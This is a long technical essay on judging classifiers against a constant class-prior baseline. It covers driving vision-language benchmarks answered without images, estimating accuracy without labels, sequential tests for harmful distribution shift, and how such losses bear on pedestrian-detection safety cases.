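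Kang and colleagues' finding is compatible with the common view that networks make confident errors on unfamiliar images, because confidence can fall while accuracy falls faster. They measured the distance between the outputs and the training prior without using the labels, so their result can't show whether confidence or accuracy fell further.

Calibration measures can't show whether a model beats the prior either, for the reason given earlier for ECE. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) is a large comparison of how shift affects the accuracy and calibration of methods for estimating uncertainty. Log-loss and the Brier score are the figures to compare with the prior's. If the 1,000 classes of ImageNet are equally common, the prior has a log-loss of 6.908 nats and a Brier score of 0.999, summed over the classes. A network can therefore have a high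 log-loss on corrupted ImageNet photographs and still be far better than the prior.

The speech detectors did not move close enough to their training prior to avoid doing worse than the baseline. ResNet18 had a Cllr of 5.9. If it had fallen back on its training prior, its log-likelihood ratios would have been close to 0 and its Cllr close to 1. One possible reason it did not is that the test attacks resemble the deliberately altered digits more than blur or noise, because the attacks' builders had adjusted them to fool detectors.

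Developers can choose a network's default output for unfamiliar inputs. Kang and colleagues gave a program one point for a correct label, minus four for a wrong one and nothing for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class scores −3.5 points on average, while always abstaining scores 0. A network trained to predict the points for each action should therefore tend to abstain on unfamiliar images. In tests on four datasets, it abstained more often as the images became less familiar, and it scored higher than a standard classifier, which almost never abstained. Under these rules, a classifier that always answers must be more than 80% accurate to outscore one that always abstains. With ten equally common classes, 60% accuracy would be far above the 10% from always naming one class, but it would still score lower than always abstaining.

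### Driving: answers without the image

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and replies in words. Developers hope such models can explain a car's decisions. The natural baseline here gets the question but not the image of the road, so it can use any clues in the wording.

In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) built DriveBench, a test with 19,200 frames and 20,498 questions. They ran 12 models on clear images, on 15 kinds of corrupted image and on completely black images. The questions come from an earlier dataset, DriveLM, in which a program that always answered "going straight" would have been right on about 78.6% of the multiple-choice questions about the car's own movement. Xie and colleagues therefore resampled the questions to balance the answers.

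The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the seven models tested on both clear and black images. Perception questions are about how another road user is moving and have three options. Behaviour questions are about what the car itself will do next and have four options.

| Model | Perception, clear | Perception, black | Behaviour, clear | Behaviour, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 | 25.5 | 24.0 |
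| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 | 33.5 | 24.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 32.5 | 33.0 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 | 26.5 | 30.0 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 | 36.5 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0 | 56.5 | 30.0 | 23.0 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0 | 23.5 | 23.0 | 36.5 |
| Uniform random guess | 33 | 33 | 25 | 25 |

On the perception questions, three of the seven models did at least as well with a black image as with a clear one. People scored 93.3% on a sample of these questions, so the images do contain the answer. On the behaviour questions, people scored 69.5% and no model exceeded 40%. Every accuracy in the table is a multiple of half a point, which suggests about 200 questions per task. With that many questions, a score must differ from 25% by about six points to be distinguishable from random guessing, and four of the seven models differ by less than that on clear images.

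Random guessing may be too low a baseline for perception. Xie and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" under every kind of corruption, whatever the image showed. If the 13B version did the same on the clear and black images, its score of 50.0 on both would mean that "going ahead" is the right answer to half the questions. Always guessing the most common answer would then score 50%, and GPT-4o's lead over the baseline would shrink from 26 points to 9.

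GPT-4o scored 59.5% without any image, so the questions must contain clues. They include the camera's name and the object's position in the picture, and Xie and colleagues show that a model can use these to guess which way the object is moving. As with the hospitals in the chest X-ray study, a model should get no credit for the camera's name, which the car's software already has.

Balanced questions make it easier to see whether a model uses the image, but the scores don't reflect performance in ordinary driving unless the evaluator reweights them by the frequencies on the road. Xie and colleagues also favoured questions that GPT-4o could answer correctly from a single frame. This is the opposite of ImageNet-A's selection and, if anything, raises GPT-4o's score.

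Open-ended answers are harder to compare with a baseline. Xie and colleagues had another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, grade them out of 100. GPT-4o's advice on what the car should do averaged 75.8 with clear images and 73.2 with black ones. Its predictions about other road users averaged 51.3 and 49.1. Sensible general advice, such as keeping a safe distance, earns a high grade on almost any road. A grade of 75 therefore means little unless the evaluator also grades answers to the same questions written without the image.

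One exception was DriveLM's own model, which its developers had trained for driving. When the image was black, its score fell from 44.3 to 4.7 on prediction, but only from 68.7 to 65.2 on planning.

### Driving: a program that always says "no"

*Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) tested six open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on 26,788 yes/no questions about 520 images. The questions are about the driver's decisions, such as whether to turn on the headlights. A program derived the correct answers from existing labels for weather, traffic lights and road users.

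When accuracy is reported separately for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose answer is "no", a reader can work out the class balance, because the overall accuracy is the weighted average of the two. For example, on questions about where road users are and what they will do, Qwen2.5-VL scored 51.3% on "yes" questions, 88.0% on "no" questions and 78.8% overall. The share of "yes" questions must be (88.0 − 78.8)/(88.0 − 51.3), or 25%, so always answering "no" would score about 75%.

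| Model | Accuracy | Correct answer "yes" | Correct answer "no" | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moondream 2B | 36.2 | 92.3 | 14.2 | 53.3 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 69.3 | 51.9 | 75.1 | 63.5 |
| SmolVLM 2.2B | 72.1 | 41.3 | 83.5 | 62.4 |
| LLaVA-OV 8B | 71.8 | 62.4 | 74.9 | 68.7 |
| InternVL3 8B | 72.1 | 67.1 | 73.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 78.8 | 51.3 | 88.0 | 69.7 |
| Always "no" | about 75 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

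Five of the six models do worse than the program that always outputs "no". The share of "yes" differs slightly between models, partly because Gangisetty and colleagues left out unclear replies, but the same five still do worse even with each model's own share in place of the 25%.

All six balanced accuracies are above 50%, so each model would be useful at some weighting of the two kinds of error. LLaVA-OV beats both always answering "yes" and always answering "no" if a wrong "no" is between 1.2 and 6.0 times as bad as a wrong "yes". No single ratio suits the whole test, though, because a wrong "no" can mean missing a pedestrian on one question and a parked car on another.

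On two other sets of questions, about bad weather and about junctions, the same calculation gives about 54% to 56% "no" answers. All six models beat that figure, with accuracies from 60.1% to 80.2%. This is a low standard because a program can use the question without seeing the image. If the answer to the headlight question is usually "yes" and the answer to the overtaking question is usually "no", giving each question its most common answer will beat giving every question the same answer. Gangisetty and colleagues also ran the models with a blank image, which comes closer to this stronger baseline, and they describe the results as strong.

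A model that scores below 50% on yes/no questions does worse than always guessing the more common answer, even if the class balance is unknown. Moondream scored 36.6% on clear daytime scenes, where it tended to recommend unnecessary precautions. On questions about hazards at junctions, Moondream scored 34.0%, PaliGemma 38.1% and SmolVLM 47.7%, while InternVL3 scored 80.9%. SmolVLM scored 73.5% on junctions overall, despite doing worse than the majority guess on the hazard questions, which matter most for safety.

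All six models were more accurate on night scenes than on clear daytime ones. Gangisetty and colleagues suggest that many precautions are appropriate at night, so a model can do well by tending to say "yes". This can't be the whole explanation, because SmolVLM said "yes" to fewer than half of the weather questions that called for it, yet scored 79.6% at night. Reporting the majority answer for each lighting condition would show how much of the improvement comes from a change in class balance.

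Gangisetty and colleagues tested whether the answers depend on the image by altering clear scenes to show fog, rain or snow and asking the same questions again. A model that always guesses the same answer would never change it. The share of answers that changed ranged from 13.4% for Moondream to 39.3% for PaliGemma. A changed answer isn't necessarily correct, however. PaliGemma's accuracy on the weather questions was only 66.7%, compared with 78.3% for LLaVA-OV, which changed its answers less often.

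They also added a negation to each question, which reverses the correct answer. Four of the six models then scored below 50% on the weather questions. Moondream's accuracy fell from 60.1% to 36.6%, close to the 39.9% it would have scored by ignoring "not" and repeating its original answers. Qwen2.5-VL scored 73.4%, so even a small open model can handle the change. The models in both driving tests are small or several generations old, so their scores are not evidence about the most capable current systems.

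### When refusing to answer counts as an error

A low score without an image is not necessarily a fault. Phi-3 and Qwen2-VL 72B scored 17.5% and 23.5% on the perception questions with black images, well below a random guess. A model that correctly replied, as it should in a car, that it couldn't see anything would also score low.

Xie and colleagues observed such replies when they mentioned the corruption in the question. LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy fell by 20.6 points on dark images and 37.0 points on images with water on the lens, and models began to answer that they couldn't determine how an object was moving. Without the hint, the models usually gave a confident answer based on general knowledge. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points to methods that let a model abstain when its answer is too unreliable. An evaluator who wants to reward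 this has to count refusals separately and assign them a penalty, as in the clinic that refers uncertain X-rays to a radiologist. The baseline must then be allowed to abstain too. If the image is black, the best constant response may be to hand over control or stop the car.

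## Monitoring for the failure after deployment

Comparing a classifier with the class prior requires labels, which often arrive late or never once the classifier is in use. A car's camera, for example, stores frames without labels, so someone has to label them afterwards. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) notes that labels in healthcare are expensive or need a person's judgement, and that a model predicting future events may have no labels at all when its users need to check it.

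Many operators monitor the inputs and raise an alarm when these no longer resemble the training data. But Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, note that detecting a shift doesn't show how it affects the model. The change may be harmless, or it may come from a fault in the software that prepares the inputs. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate accuracy itself from unlabelled data.

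### Average confidence and difference of confidences

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the classifier's average confidence, which is the mean probability of its top class across all inputs. This estimate is correct if the classifier is calibrated on the deployment data.

*Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, by Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, tested average confidence as an estimate of accuracy. It used 12 networks trained on ImageNet and six sets of images that differ from ImageNet in natural ways, such as video frames and sketches. The estimate was off by 9.2 percentage points on average, compared with about 23 points when assuming that accuracy had not changed.

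Their own method, the *difference of confidences*, allows for a classifier that is always somewhat overconfident. The evaluator subtracts the average confidence on deployment data from the average confidence on labelled validation data. In the basic version, this difference is the estimated drop in accuracy. In the fitted version, the evaluator corrupts images whose labels are known, fits a straight line that predicts the drop in accuracy from the drop in confidence, and applies it to the deployment data. This assumes that confidence and accuracy fall together in deployment as they did on the corrupted images. The basic version had an average error of 7.2 points and the fitted version 5.0.

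The method did worse than plain average confidence on two kinds of blur. It also failed on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a network misclassified them. Accuracy there averaged 87 points below its usual level, and the fitted version's estimate was off by 38.9 points. Fitting the line to natural shifts instead of artificial ones reduced the error to 29.3 points, still far too large to tell whether a network beats a constant guess.

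Even an error of 5 points can be too large for this purpose, as in the running example, where the classifier leads the majority guess by one point. The same error matters little with 1,000 equally common classes, where a constant guess is right 0.1% of the time.

### Estimation under covariate shift

*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2024) presents PAPE, a method that recalibrates a classifier's outputs for the deployment data before using them to estimate performance. PAPE needs labelled reference data from before the shift and unlabelled data from after it.

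1. Train a second model to tell reference inputs from deployment inputs. Its outputs give each reference item a weight, which is an estimate of how much more common such inputs are in deployment.
2. Fit a map from the classifier's outputs to class probabilities on the reference labels, using these weights.
3. Apply the map to the deployment outputs. A flagged item with a mapped probability of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a true positive and 0.3 of a false positive. An unflagged item with the same probability counts as 0.7 of a miss and 0.3 of a true negative.
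4. Calculate accuracy, F1 or another metric from the totals.

The method assumes covariate shift and requires reference data that include every kind of input that occurs in deployment. Białek and colleagues prove that, for a metric such as accuracy, the estimate's error is at most the average calibration error that remains in the deployment data after the map is applied.

PAPE was tested on 959 pairings of a classifier with a US census dataset, in batches of 2,000 people. Each error was divided by the metric's standard error for that batch size. For accuracy, PAPE's average error was 0.97 standard errors, compared with 1.08 for the same method without weights, 1.13 for the difference of confidences and 1.62 for assuming that accuracy had not changed. At an accuracy of 0.80, 0.97 standard errors is about 0.9 percentage points. The advantage was larger for F1, where PAPE's average error was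 0.90 standard errors, compared with 2.53 for assuming no change.

On eight other datasets, whose shifts need not be covariate shifts, PAPE's error in estimating accuracy rose to 1.52 but was still the lowest of the methods tested. All these data are tables with a modest number of columns. Białek and colleagues say the weights become harder to estimate as the number of input dimensions grows, so the census results may not hold for camera images.

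### How overconfidence hides the loss

The classifier in the running example outputs either 0.99 or 0.01, so its confidence is 0.99 on every frame, but its accuracy is 0.91. The table shows what each method would estimate if each class looked the same on the road as in the balanced validation data. "Confidence-based" means steps 3 and 4 above with a map fitted to the data named. PAPE's weights would change nothing here if the second model could not distinguish between frames with the same classifier output.

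| Method | Estimated accuracy | Estimated accuracy of the majority guess |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.990 | 0.902 |
| Difference of confidences, basic version | 0.728 | No estimate |
| Confidence-based, balanced validation data | 0.680 | 0.605 |
| Confidence-based, labelled frames from the road | 0.910 | 0.900 |
| True value | 0.910 | 0.900 |

The difference of confidences is 0 because the confidence never changes, so the estimate is the accuracy on the validation data. If fog made the classifier miss every pedestrian, the estimate would still be 0.728 as long as the outputs were 0.99 and 0.01. The map from balanced data fails because this is a label shift, which breaks the assumption of covariate shift. The map implies that 39.5% of road frames show a pedestrian, and an operator whose traffic count put the share at 10% would notice the mistake. The map from labelled road frames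 gives the right answer, but fitting it requires the labels that the method was supposed to replace.

Average confidence has a worse fault, because it can never show a loss to the prior. Suppose a monitor treats each output s as the true probability of a pedestrian. It then estimates the classifier's log-loss as the average entropy of the outputs, E[H(s)], and the prior's log-loss as the entropy of the average output, H(E[s]). Entropy is a concave function, which means that

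E[H(s)] ≤ H(E[s])

for any outputs whatever. In the running example, the monitor would estimate a log-loss of 0.056 nats for the classifier and 0.321 for the prior, a ratio of 0.17. The true ratio is 1.30. If the outputs were 0.999 and 0.001, the true ratio would rise to 1.92 and the estimated accuracy would rise too, to 0.999. The overconfidence that makes the classifier do worse than the prior also makes it look better to the monitor.

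A fall in confidence can still be a useful warning, since the outputs of many networks drift towards a constant on unfamiliar images, but steady confidence is not evidence that the classifier is working.

### Why inputs alone are not enough

Better statistics cannot remove this problem. Let g be any rule that assigns a class, 0 or 1, to each input, and consider two worlds:

- World A: inputs x come from the distribution p(x), and the correct class is g(x).
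- World B: inputs x come from the same distribution p(x), and the correct class is 1 − g(x).

The classifier receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs in both worlds, so any method that uses only inputs and outputs must give the same estimate of accuracy in both. But a classifier with an accuracy of 0.91 in world A has an accuracy of 0.09 in world B, so any estimate is wrong by at least 0.41 in one of them.

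Outside knowledge may rule out one of the worlds. If 10% of frames show a pedestrian in world A, then 90% do in world B, so a traffic count would show which world is the actual one. A count would not help in the cow and camel example above, because the class shares there did not change.

Białek and colleagues accept this limit and say that estimation without labels requires assumptions about the shift. The method in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* tracks disagreement between models, and its guarantees also depend on assumptions about how the data change. An operator can use such methods to decide where to look first, but needs at least a few labels to check whether the assumptions hold.

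### A sequential test for harmful shift

With a small stream of labels, an operator will want to check the result every day. The fixed-sample intervals described earlier don't allow this, because each check adds another chance of a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated an ordinary lower bound with a 10% error rate. The bound was wrong about as often as it should be when they checked it once, but when they recalculated it as data arrived, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%.

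The test compares the classifier's average loss in deployment with its average loss on the original data, and raises an alarm only if the increase exceeds a tolerance ε chosen beforehand. It stays valid however often the operator checks the results.

1. From labelled original data, calculate an upper confidence bound U on the original loss.
2. After each new deployment label, calculate a lower confidence bound L on the deployment loss, using a method that keeps L below the true value at all times at once with high probability.
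3. Raise an alarm when L > U + ε.

If U fails with probability at most 2.5% and L ever fails with probability at most 2.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. In the simulations, U was about 2.5 percentage points above the error rate measured on 1,000 labelled original items. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, L had to exceed that measured rate by about 7.5 percentage points before an alarm was raised.

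The tolerance separates harmful shifts from harmless ones. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on handwritten digits, tested it on distorted ones, and set an alarm to go off if the error rate rose by 10 percentage points. Only moving the digits sideways or up and down consistently set it off, although a person would arguably find this the mildest distortion.

Labels may arrive in delayed batches, and the deployment data may keep drifting. When the data drifts, the test uses bounds on the *running risk*, the average expected loss over all deployment items so far. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also starts from the running risk and aims to shorten the time before a correct alarm.

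### Testing the difference from the baseline

This test compares a classifier with its own past performance, so it can fail to detect that the classifier has become worse than the prior. Suppose the car moves from the road with 10% pedestrians to the quiet road with 1%. The classifier's Brier score improves from 0.088 to 0.048, so the test raises no alarm. But the prior's Brier score improves from 0.090 to 0.0099, and the classifier's score is now almost five times worse than the prior's.

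The test can be adapted to catch this, though Podkopaev and Ramdas do not propose the adaptation. The adapted test checks whether the mean of dᵢ is above 0, where dᵢ is the classifier's loss minus the baseline's loss on labelled frame i. Since the threshold is now a fixed number, the test no longer needs the bound U. The closest precedent is *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021), which calculates intervals, valid at all times, for the average score difference between two forecasters. Small differences can take a long time to show. When Choe and Ramdas compared the website FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 baseball games, the interval showed a lead for the betting odds only from about the 10,000th game.

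A simple form of the test works as a series of bets, a technique Podkopaev and Ramdas use for their tightest bounds. A gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the classifier will do worse than the prior. After each labelled frame, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1 + dᵢ/2, which requires dᵢ to lie between −1 and 1. If the classifier's expected loss is never above the baseline's, the bets are never favourable, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. An operator who accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm therefore raises the alarm when the wealth reaches 20.

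On the quiet road, the prior's output is 0.01, the same as the classifier's output for unflagged frames, so only flagged frames change the wealth. With the Brier score, a false alarm multiplies the wealth by 1.49 and a correct flag multiplies it by 0.51. Since there are nearly nine false alarms for every correct flag, the wealth reaches 20 after a little over 200 labelled frames on average.

If conditions drift, an alarm from this simple form shows only that the classifier was worse than the baseline at some time, not on average over the whole period. To test the average, the operator needs the bounds that Podkopaev and Ramdas use for the running risk.

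### Bounded scores and the baseline's prior

The Brier score suits the test because with two classes no single loss can exceed 1. Log-loss has no upper limit, and Podkopaev and Ramdas explain that without one, we cannot tell how far the observed average loss is from the true average without further assumptions.

But on the road with 10% pedestrians, the running example does worse than the prior on log-loss and not on the Brier score, so a Brier test should not give an alarm. If log-loss matters because another program uses the probabilities in its own calculations, the operator can test it after clipping both predictors' outputs to between 0.01 and 0.99. The difference between their log-losses on any frame is then at most ln 99, or 4.6 nats, and dividing by ln 99 brings it into the required range. This test would need about 800 labelled frames to detect that the running example does worse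 than the prior.

Clipping lowers the measured loss on some confident errors. It can also add up to 0.01 nats to the loss on a correct frame, so a deficit smaller than that might come from clipping. A larger deficit would exist without clipping too, provided the baseline's output lies within the clipping range.

The baseline's prior should follow the class frequencies, but for each frame it may use only the labels that had arrived when the classifier processed that frame. Choe and Ramdas apply the same rule to their forecasters, which may use all past outcomes and any side information available before each prediction. If the operator instead took the pedestrian share from the whole month, the baseline would use labels that had not yet arrived, and the limit on false alarms would no longer hold.

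One workable formula starts from an independent estimate and treats it as a number of earlier labels. With a traffic count of 10%, treated as 100 labels, the prior is

(10 + pedestrian frames) / (100 + labelled frames).

The estimated prior can never be exactly 0 or 1. After 400 labelled frames on the quiet road, about 4 of them with a pedestrian, it would be 14/500, or 2.8%. Counting only the latest 500 labels lets the prior adapt faster if the frequencies change again. A prior that adapts slowly makes the baseline slightly too easy to beat, but that hardly matters here, because even a baseline that still output 10% on the quiet road would have a Brier score of 0.018, better than the classifier's 0.048.

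### A monitoring routine

The operator should log the classifier's output, the resulting decision, the model version, the time and the slice, such as night or rain, for every frame. For frames that people will label, the operator should also log the image and the baseline's prior at that moment. Details such as camera exposure and the preprocessing software version help distinguish a faulty pipeline from a change on the road, the two sources of shift that Leest and colleagues identify.

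The frames to label should be chosen at random. Choosing those on which the classifier is least confident, a common way to save labelling effort, would miss the confident errors that cause the loss. In the running example, every frame has the same confidence. The sample should also include only one frame per scene, to keep the frames independent.

A single test that runs for years becomes slow to react, because the gambler's wealth shrinks while the classifier beats the prior. If the wealth has fallen to one millionth, it would take almost 1,000 extra labelled frames to return to 1 at the loss on the quiet road. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a standard remedy, which is to start a new test at every time step and raise the alarm when any of them reaches its threshold. The average time to a false alarm is then at least 1/δ steps.

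Suppose people label 100 frames a day and the operator starts one test each day. To average at most one false alarm a year, the operator sets δ to 1/365, so each test raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 365. Detecting the loss on the quiet road would then take about four days, and detecting the log-loss deficit on the busier road about 16 days, plus any delay in labelling. With ten slices, each with its own prior and tests, the threshold would be 3,650. Each slice would need about 40% more labels than before, so rare but dangerous conditions may need a larger share of the labels.

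Signals that don't require labels can serve as early warnings. If the model's average output moves away from the known pedestrian share, or its confidence drops, the operator can label more frames that day. An alarm from the labelled test justifies changing what the system does.

The right fallback depends on which score has failed, so it makes sense to run the same test on decision cost, with the best constant decision as the baseline. On the quiet road with a cost ratio of 20, the classifier's decisions still have a 28% lower cost than never braking, even though its probabilities are far worse than the prior. The car could keep using the classifier's flags for braking and give its planner the pedestrian rate for that road instead of the classifier's probabilities. If the decisions also do worse than their baseline, the system should switch to the best constant decision for that slice, rely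 on another sensor or hand control to the driver.

The operator can then look for the cause with the checks described earlier. Before the repaired classifier returns to use, it should pass the reverse test on new labels, in which the gambler bets that the classifier does better than the prior.

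## What a loss to the baseline does to a safety claim

Developers of safety-critical systems often have to write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. If the system processes images or sound, part of the argument is about a classifier, and a loss to the baseline can show that this part is wrong.

### The premises of a perception claim

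*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for the pedestrian-recognition component of an automatic emergency brake. The case's top claim is that the component meets its allocated safety requirements throughout the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the designers intend the system to operate. The argument follows AMLAS, a method for building such cases in stages, from the system's hazards through the training data to deployment (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*).

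For the car camera in the running example, a simple version of the claim has three premises:

1. The classifier supplies information about pedestrians that the car would not otherwise have.
2. It does so throughout the operational design domain.
3. The rest of the system uses this information correctly.

If all three premises are true, the classifier makes the car safer in those conditions. We would need a numerical target to tell whether it makes the car safe enough, and the premises don't include one.

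The table shows which premise is in trouble after each kind of loss on deployment data.

| Finding | Premise in doubt | What may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised expected cost above 1 at the system's cost ratio | 3 | Premise 1, if the outputs have resolution |
| Normalised log-loss above 1 | 3, if another part of the system treats the outputs as probabilities | Premise 1, and premise 3 if the system only compares the output with a suitable threshold |
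| Either ratio above 1 in one slice | 2 | The claim for the other conditions |
| No measurable resolution on an adequate sample | 1 | Nothing that depends on the classifier |

The running example has a log-loss clearly above the prior's, so premise 3 fails for any planner that uses its probabilities as they stand. The cost ratio is 1.16, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.47, so the classifier may or may not do worse than always braking. That inconclusive result is not enough for a safety case, because the developers have to show that premise 3 is true.

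*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of AMLAS, distinguishes safety claims from performance claims. A safety claim holds only for a stated system, a role in that system, an environment and a set of hazards. A classifier can therefore support a safety claim in one car but not in another, even if its outputs are identical in both.

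Premise 3 is easy to overlook because developers often write it as an assumption. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) proposes a template that connects a perception component's error rates to the risk of a crash. Its top claim is that the probability of a crash caused by the component's errors stays within a limit, assuming all other components operate as designed. That assumption can be true while premise 3 is false, because a planner designed for calibrated probabilities may work as designed and still make bad decisions if the camera's probabilities are wrong.

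### Why a good pooled score does not rescue the claim

Premise 2 covers every condition in the operational design domain, but a pooled score is an average, so a good result in common conditions can hide a bad one in rare conditions. Suppose a better detector runs on 10,000 frames, of which 500 are foggy. One frame in ten shows a pedestrian, with or without fog, and a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms.

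| | Pedestrians missed | False alarms | Cost | Cost of always braking | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 50 of 950 | 400 | 1,400 | 8,550 | 0.16 |
| Fog | 40 of 50 | 20 | 820 | 450 | 1.82 |
| All frames | 90 of 1,000 | 420 | 2,220 | 9,000 | 0.25 |

The detector misses four out of five pedestrians in fog, yet its pooled ratio of 0.25 looks excellent. Even if it got every foggy frame wrong, the pooled ratio would be only 0.32, so no pooled result could have revealed the problem.

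A safety case does not need premise 2 in this strict form. In the template by Salay and colleagues, developers limit how often a condition such as fog occurs and how often the component makes dangerous errors in it. A high error rate may then be acceptable if the condition is rare enough. This is a reasonable way to argue about total risk, but it makes the safety claim depend on how often fog occurs. If 30% of the frames were foggy instead of 5%, the same detector would miss about 277 of 1,000 pedestrians instead of 90. The argument also does not justify using the detector in fog, where always braking would do little more than half as much harm.

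Designers who rely on average accuracy can also make the rest of the system worse. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car whose pedestrian detector must be 80% accurate. To compensate for errors in single frames, the car takes the majority result over several consecutive frames. With five frames and independent errors, the majority would be right 94% of the time. But if a pedestrian's dark coat causes the same error in all five frames, voting doesn't help. In the fog described above, where the detector misses 80% of pedestrians, a majority vote over five independent frames would raise the miss rate to 94%.

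### How an overconfident camera cancels a correct warning

Many cars combine several sensors, and developers may argue that a second sensor makes up for the weaknesses of the first. Suppose the car in the running example also has a radar that returns an echo for 90 of the 100 frames with a pedestrian and 210 of the 900 without one. An echo alone means a 30% chance of a pedestrian, and no echo means a 1.4% chance. With a miss as bad as 20 false alarms, the car should brake if the chance exceeds 1/21, or 4.8%, so an echo is enough reason to brake.

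Now suppose the radar returns an echo and the camera outputs 0.01. If the two sensors err independently within each class, the planner can multiply the odds from the radar by the camera's *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the camera's output is with a pedestrian than without one. To calculate this ratio from the output, the planner divides the output's odds by the prior odds:

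(0.01/0.99) / (0.10/0.90) = 0.091.

But the camera outputs 0.01 for 50% of the frames with a pedestrian and for 95.6% of the frames without one, so the true ratio is 0.50/0.956 = 0.52.

| Evidence added to the radar echo | Likelihood ratio | Combined chance of a pedestrian | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera's 0.01, taken at face value | 0.091 | 0.04 | Drive on |
| Camera's 0.01, with its true ratio | 0.52 | 0.18 | Brake |
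| Deployment prior instead of the camera | 1 | 0.30 | Brake |

The radar's warning was enough to justify braking, but the camera's overconfidence cancelled it. About 18% of frames with a radar echo and a camera output of 0.01 show a pedestrian. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm per frame is 3.7 units for driving on and 0.8 for braking. If the camera had output the prior for every frame, its likelihood ratio would have been 1 and the car would have braked.

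When the camera outputs 0.01, the planner wrongly drives on if the radar alone gives a chance of a pedestrian between 8.7% and 35%. Because the classifier was trained on balanced data, the planner's designers might instead divide the camera's output odds by the balanced prior odds of 1. That would be correct for calibrated outputs, but here it reduces the likelihood ratio to 0.010, and the planner could then drive on even when the radar alone gives an 83% chance of a pedestrian.

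The next table gives the expected results for all 1,000 frames.

| System | Pedestrians missed | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always brake | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Radar alone | 10 | 210 | 410 |
| Camera alone | 50 | 40 | 1,040 |
| Radar and camera | 50 | 40 | 1,040 |
| Recalibrated camera alone | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Radar and recalibrated camera | 5 | 241 | 341 |

The combined system makes the same decisions as the camera alone, because the camera's extreme outputs always outweigh the radar. The car would perform better without the camera. Hawkins and colleagues note that redundancy from components that don't use machine learning may reduce the assurance that the learned component needs. A developer would be wrong to rely on that here, because the radar provides no protection unless it can affect the planner's decision.

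The recalibrated outputs of 0.556 and 0.055 both exceed the 4.8% braking threshold, so the recalibrated camera alone would only tie with always braking. Together with the radar, however, it reduces the total cost to 341, 17% less than with the radar alone. When the radar gets no echo, a camera flag raises the chance of a pedestrian from 1.4% to 14%, which is above the threshold, so the car brakes for five of the ten pedestrians that the radar misses.

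This gain depends on the two sensors making independent errors. If a parked van hides the same ten pedestrians from both, the camera's extra flags catch none of them. The total penalty is then 441, higher than with the radar alone, even though each sensor is perfectly calibrated on its own. The developers therefore need to test the sensors together.

One way to do so is to run the whole system on labelled data, then run it again with the camera's output fixed at the deployment prior. In this example the cost would fall from 1,040 to 410, so the camera makes the system worse. The organisers of ASVspoof 5 made a similar comparison when they replaced a fake-voice detector with random guesses.

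### What beating the baseline leaves open

A loss to the class-prior baseline is a reason to doubt a safety claim, but a win removes only one objection to it, because a classifier can beat the baseline and still be far from safe. On the quiet road where 1% of frames show a pedestrian, at a cost ratio of 20, the classifier in the running example has 0.72 times the cost of the best constant decision, but it still misses half the pedestrians.

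Developers therefore need a stronger reference as well. Hawkins and colleagues suggest basing acceptable risk on an existing system, established standards or the views of experts and users. In their example of a system that refers patients with eye disease, the researchers compared the classifier with eight specialists on the same cases. For a car, the reference could be the current braking system or an attentive human driver.

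The comparison also treats every frame alike, although missing a nearby vehicle may be hazardous and missing a distant one may be harmless. Salay and colleagues therefore count *hazardous misperception patterns*, which are sequences of errors that would cause a crash in a given situation. One pattern might be missing objects within 20 metres in at least 30% of the frames. In the running example, the normalised expected cost is the same whether the 50 misses are single frames from 50 different pedestrians or 50 consecutive frames of one pedestrian. In the first case, the car's software could probably disregard the misses, because a pedestrian can't disappear for a tenth of a second. In the second, the car might hit the pedestrian.

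Conversely, a high log-loss does not necessarily lead to harmful decisions. Flores and colleagues point out that a system with one fixed threshold needs correct probabilities only around that threshold. It makes the right decisions if the true share of positives is above the threshold among the cases it flags and below it among the rest. One of the speech detectors above could therefore have a worse Cllr than the prior and still make useful decisions.

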